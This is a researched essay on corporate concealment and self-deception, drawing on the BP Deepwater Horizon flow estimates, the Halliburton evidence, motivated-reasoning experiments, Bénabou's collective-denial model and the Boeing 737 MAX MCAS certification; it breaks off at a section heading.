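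BP also had a financial reason to prefer a low figure. The oil flowed for 87 days, so at $1,100 a barrel the maximum penalty would have been about $480 million for a leak of 5,000 barrels a day and about $5.7 billion for one of 60,000. A low estimate would have reduced the penalty only if later measurements had supported it, and the incentive doesn't show that anyone at BP made this calculation.

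### David Rainey

On 14 May the chairman of a House subcommittee wrote to BP, citing a professor's estimate of 70,000 barrels a day and asking for the company's figures and documents. David Rainey, a BP vice president helping to run the spill response, supplied most of the information for the reply. In its guilty plea, BP admitted that Rainey had manipulated estimates to understate the flow and withheld data that contradicted the figure of 5,000 barrels a day, and that BP had obstructed Congress through him. Meanwhile, BP's engineers were using better methods and getting much higher estimates.

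According to Skadden's *BP's Settlement With DOJ* (2012), Rainey also did not tell the BP employees and lawyers working on the reply what he was learning, so they could have believed the letter to Congress. If BP's account is correct, Rainey concealed the higher figures from his own company as well.

A jury never decided whether that account was correct. Shortly after the trial began in June 2015, Judge Kurt Engelhardt acquitted Rainey of obstructing Congress. Congressional witnesses had claimed legislative privilege, and the judge excluded all their evidence because it would have been unfair to hear only from the few staff members willing to testify for the prosecution. Heberlig (2015), who was one of Rainey's lawyers, describes the exclusion as devastating to the charge. The jury considered only whether Rainey had lied to federal investigators in a 2011 interview about how he had made his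 estimates. It acquitted him in about two hours, according to Associated Press' *Ex-BP exec David Rainey not guilty of lying in oil spill*. CBS News' *Ex-BP exec David Rainey not guilty of lying in oil spill* reported that his lawyers said he had made the figures honestly and had no reason to lie, and that Engelhardt told the jurors he agreed with them.

Rainey's acquittal is a good reason not to treat BP's admission as proof against him. BP made the admission to settle its own criminal case, and Rainey had no chance to dispute what it said about him. But the SEC's case did not depend on whether he was sincere, because BP published one low figure while it had several higher estimates in its files.

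### Halliburton's missing simulations

Halliburton blamed the cement failure on BP's use of too few centralizers. When Bartlit's team asked for evidence, Halliburton neither ran its modelling software to support the claim nor let the team use it. The team inferred that the results would not have helped the company. ABA Journal reports that Anthony Badalamenti, a former Halliburton manager, later pleaded guilty to destroying evidence and received a year's probation. Barbier called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious", including the cement tests it ran "off the side" after the accident and its destruction of computer simulations.

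He nevertheless assigned Halliburton only 3 per cent of the fault, none of it for the cement. He had concluded that the cement was in the wrong place and that its instability had not caused the blowout. Destroying the simulations suggests that someone at Halliburton feared how they would look, but it does not show that anyone there had expected the cement to fail.

### Before and after the blowout

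The evidence of deliberate concealment is much stronger for the weeks after the explosion than for the weeks before it. Some of this difference reflects a real difference in how much was concealed. The men who misread the pressure test would have risked their own lives by hiding a leak. After the explosion, BP knew the well was leaking and faced penalties that depended on how much oil escaped, which gave it a reason to hide the size of the leak.

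But concealment after the blowout was also easier to prove. The SEC and Congress could compare BP's dated public statements with its internal estimates, and giving false answers to Congress is a crime. Vidrine and Kaluza had discussed the test aloud with Transocean's drilling crew, and the crew members in the drilling cabin died that night. Transocean's record of the well data sank with the rig. Prosecutors also had little reason to look for lies about the test, because the charges they chose required only negligence.

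David Uhlmann, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, thought Rainey's acquittal showed how hard it is to prosecute individuals when a corporate culture is mainly to blame. He told gCaptain that prosecutors also had difficulty because nobody knew exactly how much oil had escaped. Proof was therefore a problem after the blowout too, and the clearest admissions of concealment came from a company, which could be fined but not imprisoned.

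Barbier also did not need to decide whether anyone at Halliburton had deliberately withheld the failed foam test results before the blowout, because he had ruled out unstable cement as a cause.

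## The 2010s: Experiments on how people persuade themselves

Judge Barbier could not tell whether Vidrine had really doubted the pressure test on the night of the blowout or only remembered doubting it. Beliefs are easier to study in an experiment, where researchers can give randomly chosen people a reason to want a certain conclusion, then pay everyone for stating privately what they think is true. If the chosen people end up more convinced than the rest, that reason must have changed their beliefs.

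### The need for a plausible reason

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use those most likely to produce it. But the second group can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable.

This limit may explain why managers in these disasters relied heavily on technical arguments. The tests on damaged O-rings gave Marshall and Thiokol a respectable reason to fly, and the bladder effect gave the men on the rig a reason to accept the pressure reading. Nobody at NASA could have made as good a case for flying with a cracked fuel duct. Motivated reasoning also requires a preference, whereas Starbuck and Milliken's perceptual filters can hide a fact from someone who has no preference.

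*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed experiments in which two people read the same file on a lawsuit, one assigned to the plaintiff's side and the other to the defendant's. Both then predicted what a judge who had read the file would award. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports that in one such experiment with 160 people, the two sides' predictions differed by about $14,500. Their views of a fair settlement differed by about $17,700.

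In a later experiment with 94 people, the two sides disagreed less if they learned their roles only after reading the file. This suggests that the bias came from how they weighed the evidence as they read, not just from a wish to defend their side afterwards. Another team repeated the experiment in 2019 and found an effect about half as large. Managers at Thiokol and BP were like the participants who learned their roles first, because they knew which result would be convenient before they saw the data.

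### Persuading oneself in order to persuade others

In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar may give himself away by fidgeting or showing the strain of defending something he doesn't believe, but someone who has already convinced himself isn't hiding a lie.

If these findings are right, Feynman's two explanations for the shuttle managers' risk figure are compatible. The managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they needed to reassure the government.

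In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory with 288 people in Munich. Participants spent ten minutes on puzzles from an intelligence test, in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had finished in the top two of their group. The other half knew nothing about the interviews yet. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and honest estimates gave them the best chance of a prize.

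An accurate group would have averaged 50 per cent. The people who did not know about the interviews averaged 57.8 per cent, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0. The difference would not have been statistically significant without one participant, who had given himself a 5 per cent chance. But in a follow-up with 400 people the gap was larger, with those who expected to persuade someone averaging 60.8 per cent and the others 54.4.

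Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence made people more persuasive. Before the interviews, they gave each persuader a hint about his result that was right only three times in four, so some people became more or less confident by luck. Each persuader then told the interviewers, in one sentence, how likely he was to have finished in the top two. For every 10 points of private confidence that a persuader gained by luck, the interviewers rated his chances about 3 points higher. Part of this effect remained after the researchers accounted for the likelihood he had stated, so interviewers seem to have also responded to his manner. The researchers trained some interviewers to spot lies, but by chance very few of the people they interviewed had received a misleading hint, so the results of the training are hard to interpret.

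The desire to persuade also affects which evidence people look for. Soldà, Ke, von Hippel and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others searched for feedback in ways that made good news more likely. This raised their confidence slightly, which made them more persuasive. In two earlier experiments that Bénabou (2013) discusses in *Groupthink*, some people even paid to avoid learning their exact rank on an IQ test or for physical attractiveness. The self-deceived bridge inspector similarly avoided possible bad news by not ordering the scan. People in these experiments also gave too little weight to bad news about their rank, but the bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, presumably because a random rank did not reflect on them.

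### Debaters with a side they did not choose

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested whether the effect would hold among experienced people who cared about the outcome. They studied 473 debaters arguing 19 topics at four international debating competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debaters came from 58 countries. Organizers announced a topic, randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against it, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare without research.

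Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely it was that a statement useful to one side was true. In a debate on the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, where countries have dropped most border checks. Debaters also estimated the chance that one side of the topic would win most of the debates in other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning money. They also divided a small sum between a neutral charity and one that suited one side of the debate.

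Debaters on the two sides held the same factual beliefs before they knew the topics. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on which side would win elsewhere. The difference in their donations was too small to distinguish from chance. The two sides had moved about equally in opposite directions, so a typical debater's beliefs had shifted by only 3 or 4 points.

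Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour made little difference. Afterwards, the gap was 5 points on the facts and 8 on the likely winners, even though debaters could name more arguments for the other side than before. When the researchers asked the factual questions again on the second day of the online events, the gap was still about 80 per cent as large as just after the debates. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts, but just as much about which side would win. The competitions' judges predicted the bias fairly well.

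It is less clear why the debaters changed their minds. On average, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. If they forgot that they had looked mainly for arguments on their own side, they would have overrated their case without wanting to believe it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that the uneven supply of arguments accounted for 14 per cent of the gap on the facts and 44 per cent of the gap on the likely winners. Their data can't show whether self-persuasion is a by-product of preparing a case or, as von Hippel and Trivers proposed, a way of becoming more convincing. Debaters whose beliefs suited their side scored slightly higher, but the evidence for this is weak.

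If self-deception is a by-product of preparing to persuade others, managers can deceive themselves without being greedy or afraid. Mulloy's job at each readiness review was to explain why the boosters could fly, and preparing that explanation might have been enough to bias him.

### Minutes and years

These effects are small. The average effect on the debaters was about a fifth of that in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory average is higher because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers choose questions that leave people plenty of room to persuade themselves. A shift of a few percentage points from around 50 per cent is also a far smaller proportional change than the difference between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle.

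The experiments also lasted a few days at most, while Mulloy defended the boosters for more than three years. Someone who repeats a claim for that long might become a little surer each time, or he might learn from colleagues and test results that he is wrong. These experiments were too short to show which is more likely, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to defend a claim for years.

Studies of people at work cover longer periods but are weaker evidence of cause. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study that found managers misremembered past feedback on their performance in ways that kept them overconfident. Bénabou cites another in which investment fund managers traded more actively after a good year, as if they had become more confident, but did not trade less after a bad one. Both findings are consistent with self-deception, although the fund managers might have behaved this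 way partly because they expected their bad luck to pass.

### When denial spreads

Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, asked when one person's denial would make denial more attractive to colleagues. In his model, several people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it, good with probability *q* and otherwise bad. Each person either accepts bad news or puts it out of mind and remembers the news as good. Everyone then decides whether to carry on, which costs effort *c*, or stop. While they wait for the result, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect, and a number *s* measures how much these feelings matter. Finally, each person receives

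θ × [α × own choice + (1 − α) × colleagues' average choice],

where θ is the value of the project, and a choice counts as 1 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. The smaller α is, the more a person depends on colleagues.

Suppose Anna and Ben share a project worth 10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, and α is one half. Each person who carries on therefore adds 5 to both people's payoffs if the news is good and subtracts 5 from both if it is bad. The news is good nine times in ten, carrying on costs 2, *s* is 0.6, and putting bad news out of mind costs nothing. In this case, the news turns out to be bad.

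If Ben and Anna both accept the news and stop, Anna gets 0. If Ben accepts it but Anna denies it, she spends 2 on effort and eventually loses 5. In the meantime she expects to gain 10, and that hope is worth 6 to her. Her total is −1, so she is better off accepting the news when Ben does.

If Ben denies the news and carries on, Anna loses 5 even if she stops. Dreading that loss takes away another 3, for a total of −8. If she denies the news too, she spends 2 and eventually loses 10. But while she waits, she expects a gain of 8, and this hope is worth 4.8. She is only 90 per cent sure that the project is good, because she knows that she tends to remember bad news as good. Her total is −7.2, so this time she is better off in denial.

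| Anna's response to the bad news | If Ben accepts it | If Ben denies it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −8 |
| She denies it | −1 | −7.2 |

Denial reduces Anna's payoff by 7 through effort and losses, whatever Ben does. Its emotional benefit to her is 6 if Ben accepts the news and 7.8 if he denies it, because she then also escapes the dread of what he is doing. She therefore does better by matching his choice. The same is true for Ben, so it is stable for both to accept the news or for both to deny it, although each is 7.2 worse off when both deny it.

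Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It depends on colleagues' mistakes being harmful. If the project were worth continuing even after bad news, Ben's optimism would help Anna and make the news easier for her to accept. Writing θ_H and θ_L for the project's value after good and bad news, Bénabou showed that acceptance and denial can both be stable, for some values of *s*, if

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

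Here the left side is 2 and the right side is 5, and both outcomes are stable when *s* is between about 0.54 and 0.70. When feelings matter less than this, both people accept the news, and when they matter more, both deny it.

Anna would also have been 90 per cent confident before any news arrived. Marshall's managers similarly kept trusting the second O-ring after a formal finding that they could not rely on it.

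Higher stakes can stop denial from spreading. If a bad project were worth −20, Anna would do better to accept the news even with Ben in denial. This is a reason to doubt that denial explains the misread test on the Deepwater Horizon, where the men's lives depended on reading it correctly. But Bénabou also found cases in which worse news pushes a realistic group into denial, especially when its members depend heavily on one another.

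In a hierarchy, a manager's mistakes can hurt subordinates much more than theirs hurt the manager, so denial tends to spread downwards. Thiokol's engineers only partly fit this, since by the summer of 1985 several of them were more worried than their managers. Bénabou also explained why groups in denial reject people who bring bad news. Once everyone has committed to the project, such a person can only take away their hope. He therefore recommended protecting dissenters before anyone has bad news to report.

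Bénabou's model shows that collective denial can make sense for each person involved, but it doesn't show that this happened at NASA or BP. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official reports. Some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis supports him. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house when prices peaked, and slower to sell as prices fell, so they apparently believed in the housing market themselves.

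There is some evidence against hope as the motive. In their follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for signs that people became overconfident to enjoy pleasant expectations and found none, though participants had only small sums at stake. Bénabou showed that denial could also spread among people who simply prefer to learn their fate later. A simpler explanation is that people learn from colleagues they trust. Bénabou deliberately excluded this from the model by giving everyone the same news, but this kind of learning seems to fit the rig better. Kaluza said he took Anderson's experience with the bladder effect as a reason to believe in it.

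### Ethical fading and paid judgement

Self-deception can also change what a person thinks a decision is about. In 2004 Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who studied decisions in business, used the term "ethical fading" for how people stop seeing the moral side of a choice. Someone may know the risks and still see only a question of cost or contracts. Bénabou cites their work in arguing that bad incentives alone do not explain most corporate fraud, because people also need to rationalize what they do.

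Mason's request that Lund put on his management hat may be an example of a moral question fading. Lund may have stopped asking whether the crew would survive and started asking whether Thiokol had enough data to refuse its customer. But Mason and Lund remembered discussing technical facts, and the request doesn't show what Lund was thinking.

Auditors face a related problem because the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose a client, so he has a motive to find them acceptable. Paid advisers have a similar motive to believe in what they sell. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, Chen and Gesche (2017) found in an experiment that people offered a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves than people without a commission. Working financial advisers have likewise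 put their own money into the poorly performing funds that they earned commissions for selling, so the bad advice they gave clients was probably sincere.

Auditing a company for years is different from advising a client for an hour, and auditors have professional standards and a reputation to protect. But Marshall's quality staff also had a conflict of interest, because they reported to the official whose hardware they were checking. More honest people in the same jobs would have had the same conflict. The staff might have been less biased if they had judged the test results before learning what the launch schedule required, just as people were less biased when they read the lawsuit file before learning which side they were on.

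## 2011–2018: What Boeing assumed and what it withheld about the 737 MAX

Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked much of the 737 MAX's design on behalf of the FAA, so they had a reason to be satisfied with what they found. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after receiving some 600,000 pages of records. The report is harsh on Boeing, but it quotes the company's emails and design documents at length and includes several of its replies.

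### Why Boeing wanted no simulator training

In December 2010 Airbus launched a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to use up to 15 per cent less fuel. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, because the business case was hard to make. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines, and Albaugh had praised it in a press release. One industry analyst estimated that a new design would have cost about $10 billion, compared with about $3 billion for new engines.

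Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to be able to move to the MAX cheaply. The FAA has five levels of training for such a change, from reading a bulletin (Level A) to flying a full simulator or the aircraft itself (Level E). Boeing aimed for Level B, which pilots could complete on a computer. In December 2011 it agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

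Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer suggested adding a computed airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and the possibility that the change might lead to simulator training. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" and said one of their mantras was "the value of a day".

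In July 2014 Boeing announced that NG pilots "will not require a simulator course" to fly the MAX. It stated this as fact, although only the FAA could decide it. The FAA was still questioning Boeing on the point and did not provisionally agree until August 2016. The people behind the announcement may have been sincerely confident, but they had to persuade customers, and Boeing had promised one customer a large discount if the claim proved wrong. In the Munich experiments, far smaller incentives had made people surer of themselves.

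### What MCAS did

The 737 sits low, and the new engines were too large to hang in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. As a result, when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, engine thrust could push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep high-speed turn required in FAA testing, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

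Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, and it then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the MAX's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

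Boeing had already put a system of the same name on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The two versions had different safeguards:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors feeding MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabilizer movements | One per activation | Repeated |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the controls | Follow the emergency procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

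Boeing therefore knew how to build a more cautious version, but the MAX's engineers may still have thought theirs was safe because they believed that pilots could easily deal with a fault.

### Four seconds or ten

That belief was central to Boeing's safety argument. If MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake, Boeing expected the pilots to notice, treat it as a runaway stabilizer and cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two switches. Boeing's design document for MCAS listed a typical observed reaction time of about four seconds, the same figure as in the FAA's guidance. Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

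If pilots took much longer to react, the rating would have to change. On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about the simulator run in which a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds. The pilot had called the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. "The reaction time was long," one Boeing employee wrote to another in an email that day, according to Fortune (2020). Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* quotes a question in the email about whether pilot training or knowledge would help. Less than four years later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

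The ten-second result also cast doubt on the single-sensor design, because it suggested that one faulty sensor and one slow pilot could destroy the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee quotes FAA guidance that no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

Boeing's engineers repeated the result in six versions of the design document between July 2015 and June 2018, beside the typical time of four seconds, so they did not hide it from one another. They probably regarded the slow run as an outlier, which would be a sincere mistake, because a typical reaction time is a poor guide to how often pilots will be too slow. If 19 pilots in 20 respond in four seconds and the other takes ten, the typical time is still four seconds, but one false activation in 20 could end in a crash.

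Boeing's simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. A sensor that wrongly reported a high angle of attack would set off MCAS, shake the control column to warn of a stall, and produce false airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not tested this combination in a simulator before certification. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), criticized the omission in September 2019. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the board thought Boeing had relied on improper assumptions about how pilots would cope with several alerts at once. The board also asked for better tools to help crews identify the most important warning.

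Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, according to CBS News. It had some grounds for them before the first crash, because the emergency procedure did work. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. On that flight and the two that crashed, no two-pilot crew saved the aircraft without help. Boeing did not have this evidence in 2016, but it did have the result of its 2012 simulator test.

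Boeing found no record that it had given the FAA the documents containing the ten-second result, and the committee found no sign that Boeing had told airlines or pilots either. At least four authorized representatives knew of the result and did not pass it on. Boeing said that no rule required it to share the documents, and the committee accepted this. But the FAA was relying on the four-second assumption, so even if the engineers thought the result unimportant, they withheld something the FAA needed to judge the claim.

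### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The original MCAS could activate only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline passengers seldom experience, and could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at low speed and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

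The engineers had a reasonable argument that tilting the stabilizer four times as far was not four times as dangerous. The push from a tail surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed the stabilizer has to tilt about four times as far to have the same effect. But this argument holds only while the aircraft stays slow. If the aircraft dives with the stabilizer still tilted, the push grows with the airspeed. MCAS could also activate again and tilt the stabilizer further.

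Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures after the change. A version of the design document dated the same day as the approval gave the new limit of 2.5 degrees and repeated the catastrophic result from 2012, when the limit was presumably still 0.6 degrees. Boeing still did not reconsider the hazard rating.

Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the engineers, who did not report to him directly, although he signed off their key decisions. If his account is true, he sincerely believed that the redesign was safe but had little justification for believing it. He had a personal interest in giving this account, though it also makes him look like a careless chief engineer.

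### Whether the FAA's information kept up

Boeing says that it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version on certification flights. The slides for the 30 March meeting partly support this, since they included an "FAA Communication Plan" for the agency's pilots to try the new software in a simulator in June and in the air in July. Boeing is unlikely to have planned this if it was trying to hide the redesign from the whole FAA.

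The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and several countries' aviation authorities, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House committee quotes its finding that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the related safety documents, to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speed. The information that did reach the FAA was fragmented and went to groups that did not talk to each other. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had too limited a role in overseeing it, to assess Boeing's proposals properly.

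The JATR also questioned whether pilots could have done what Boeing expected. Pulling back on the column moves the elevator, a hinged flap on the stabilizer. The panel thought a fuller FAA review would probably have found that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, so pulling back might not be enough to recover.

The FAA also contributed to the problem. In 2015 it decided to retain responsibility for approving the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS. Boeing submitted a version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated approval to Boeing.

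### An accurate description with a purpose

Boeing had begun to play MCAS down three years earlier. The 737 NG already had a function called speed trim that moved the stabilizer automatically, and in May 2013 a group of employees discussed whether to describe MCAS as part of it. According to one entry in their tracking system, "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money in new manuals and training. According to the minutes, from June, if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name MCAS internally and to present it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. An authorized representative, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, agreed.

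The House committee conceded that the description was accurate, because MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. Boeing's lawyer told the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and customers and had called it new. But the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely.

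This resembles the half-truth of the bridge inspector who leaves an awkward condition off her certificate. The 2013 minutes are unusually good evidence of motive because the group recorded its reason, cost, at the time. They do not show that anyone thought MCAS was unsafe. The group was discussing the weaker version, and people who think a system is harmless can easily see extra scrutiny of it as waste.

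### Mark Forkner's messages

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the redesign was approved, Mark Forkner emailed an FAA official to ask that MCAS be removed from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Forkner was the 737's chief technical pilot and dealt with the FAA over manuals and training. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which had been a fair description of the old version. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed to the request. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign.

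In November 2016, just after flying a simulator session in which MCAS was active at low speed, he told a colleague in private messages that he had unknowingly misled the regulators.

The messages are better evidence than anything he could have told investigators later, because he wrote them two years before the first crash, to a colleague he did not need to justify himself to. They strongly suggest that he believed the description he gave the FAA in March, and that by November he thought it was false. He then had a reason to correct it, but the official who had approved the deletion did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

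On 17 January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables of differences between the NG and the MAX, which regulators used to decide what training pilots needed. His earlier mistake had been honest, but he made this request after he had reason to know that the old description of MCAS no longer held.

He could have made the January request without intending to deceive anyone. He may have suspected that the simulator was at fault, or assumed that Boeing's flight-test staff had told the FAA, whose own pilots had flown the new version. Or he may have thought that the change made no difference to training, because he expected pilots to handle a fault as a runaway stabilizer whether or not they had heard of MCAS. A jury later acquitted him of fraud.

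But he was also strongly committed to keeping the training at Level B. In September 2016 Boeing had given his team an award for developing it. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would "go face to face" with any regulator who tried to require simulator sessions. That December he boasted to a colleague about the money he had saved the company by talking airlines out of them. Someone who wanted the training decision to stand would have found it easy to believe that the change didn't matter, and correcting his earlier statement would have reopened the decision.

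The committee reached no firm view on whether Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals to deceive or through poor judgement. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified in 2019 that Boeing had wanted to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful. Many of Boeing's staff may have believed that, but employees had recorded a different reason in 2013. The official report on the Lion Air crash also pointed out a flaw in Muilenburg's reasoning. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS might have mistaken it for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

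### Questions about one sensor

Some engineers asked about the weak points. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked in an email whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS, or whether the system made some check first. MCAS made no check that would have caught such a failure. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them.

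The angle-of-attack sensors were known to fail. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing considered a case in which one sensor was lost and the other then gave false readings. It judged this double failure extremely improbable and did not analyse it, although it had concluded that a slow pilot reaction would make the failure "potentially catastrophic". But a false reading from one sensor was enough to set off MCAS, even if the other sensor was working.

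On 13 June 2016, less than three months after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept working against his attempts to adjust the stabilizer for steady flight. The engineer who had asked about the sensor recommended that Boeing investigate. Two days later an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". This was wrong but probably sincere, since he had nothing to gain by misleading a colleague who could check. He may have been thinking of faults that the computer could detect.

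Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. The reply, on 20 June, was that it was not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Both aircraft later crashed in roughly this way. On 22 June a review meeting found "no real requirement violation". Boeing later said that its engineers and pilots had considered a faulty sensor triggering MCAS repeatedly and had concluded that crews could manage it with familiar techniques.

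The engineers raised the problem, discussed it and recorded their answer, so this was not a cover-up among them. Their answer depended on the same assumption about pilots as the original hazard rating, so their second look at MCAS was not an independent check. The representative did not tell the FAA about these doubts, and no rule required him to.

The committee called the 2015 question "remarkably prophetic". That judgment is partly hindsight, because nobody has counted how many equally sharp questions Boeing's engineers asked about parts that worked. But some of the criticism doesn't depend on the crashes. An engineer had asked whether one failed part could set off the system. It could, and Boeing left the design as it was. The FAA's *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first and second among its safety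 issues.

The clearest dissent came from the factory and concerned production, not MCAS. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant that built the MAX, wrote to the 737's general manager that pressure to produce aircraft was harming quality. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met the next month, Pierson said the military would have stopped production in such conditions. By his account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

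### The alert that did not work

Every MAX was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's supplier had written the software so that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display of the angle of attack, which more than 80 per cent of the fleet lacked. Boeing missed the fault when it tested the software in July 2015, and for the next two years its claim that the alert worked was a careless mistake.

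In August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX, Boeing found the problem and complained to the supplier. It then decided to put off the software fix until 2020, when it planned to introduce a larger version of the aircraft. An authorized representative agreed to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and the supplier wrongly believed that the airlines knew about the problem.

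Boeing kept delivering aircraft, and by the time of the Lion Air crash about 200 were in service with an alert that did not work. Boeing's manual for Lion Air, dated 16 August 2018, explained how the alert should work but did not mention that it was inoperative. Pilots who read it would have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that their sensors agreed. The Lion Air aircraft crashed ten weeks later with a faulty sensor. The FAA and the airlines learned that the alert was inoperative only after the crash.

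The alert is the clearest case of concealment in the record before the first crash. Some people at Boeing knew that a statement in the manual was false for most of the aircraft, and the unsent notice shows that at least one of them considered telling customers. The FAA did not regard the alert as necessary for safety, although Boeing had to provide it once it was part of the approved design. The people who postponed the repair could therefore have been sure that the aircraft was safe without it. But they still withheld the fault from pilots, who had no other way to learn that the absence of an alert meant nothing.

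## 2018–2026: Boeing's statements after the first crash and the legal cases

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. Until then, Boeing's staff could argue that pilots did not need to be told about MCAS, because they would handle any fault in it as a runaway stabilizer. The crash was evidence against that argument, and everyone who vouched for the MAX over the next five months knew about the crash.

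### Warnings that left out MCAS

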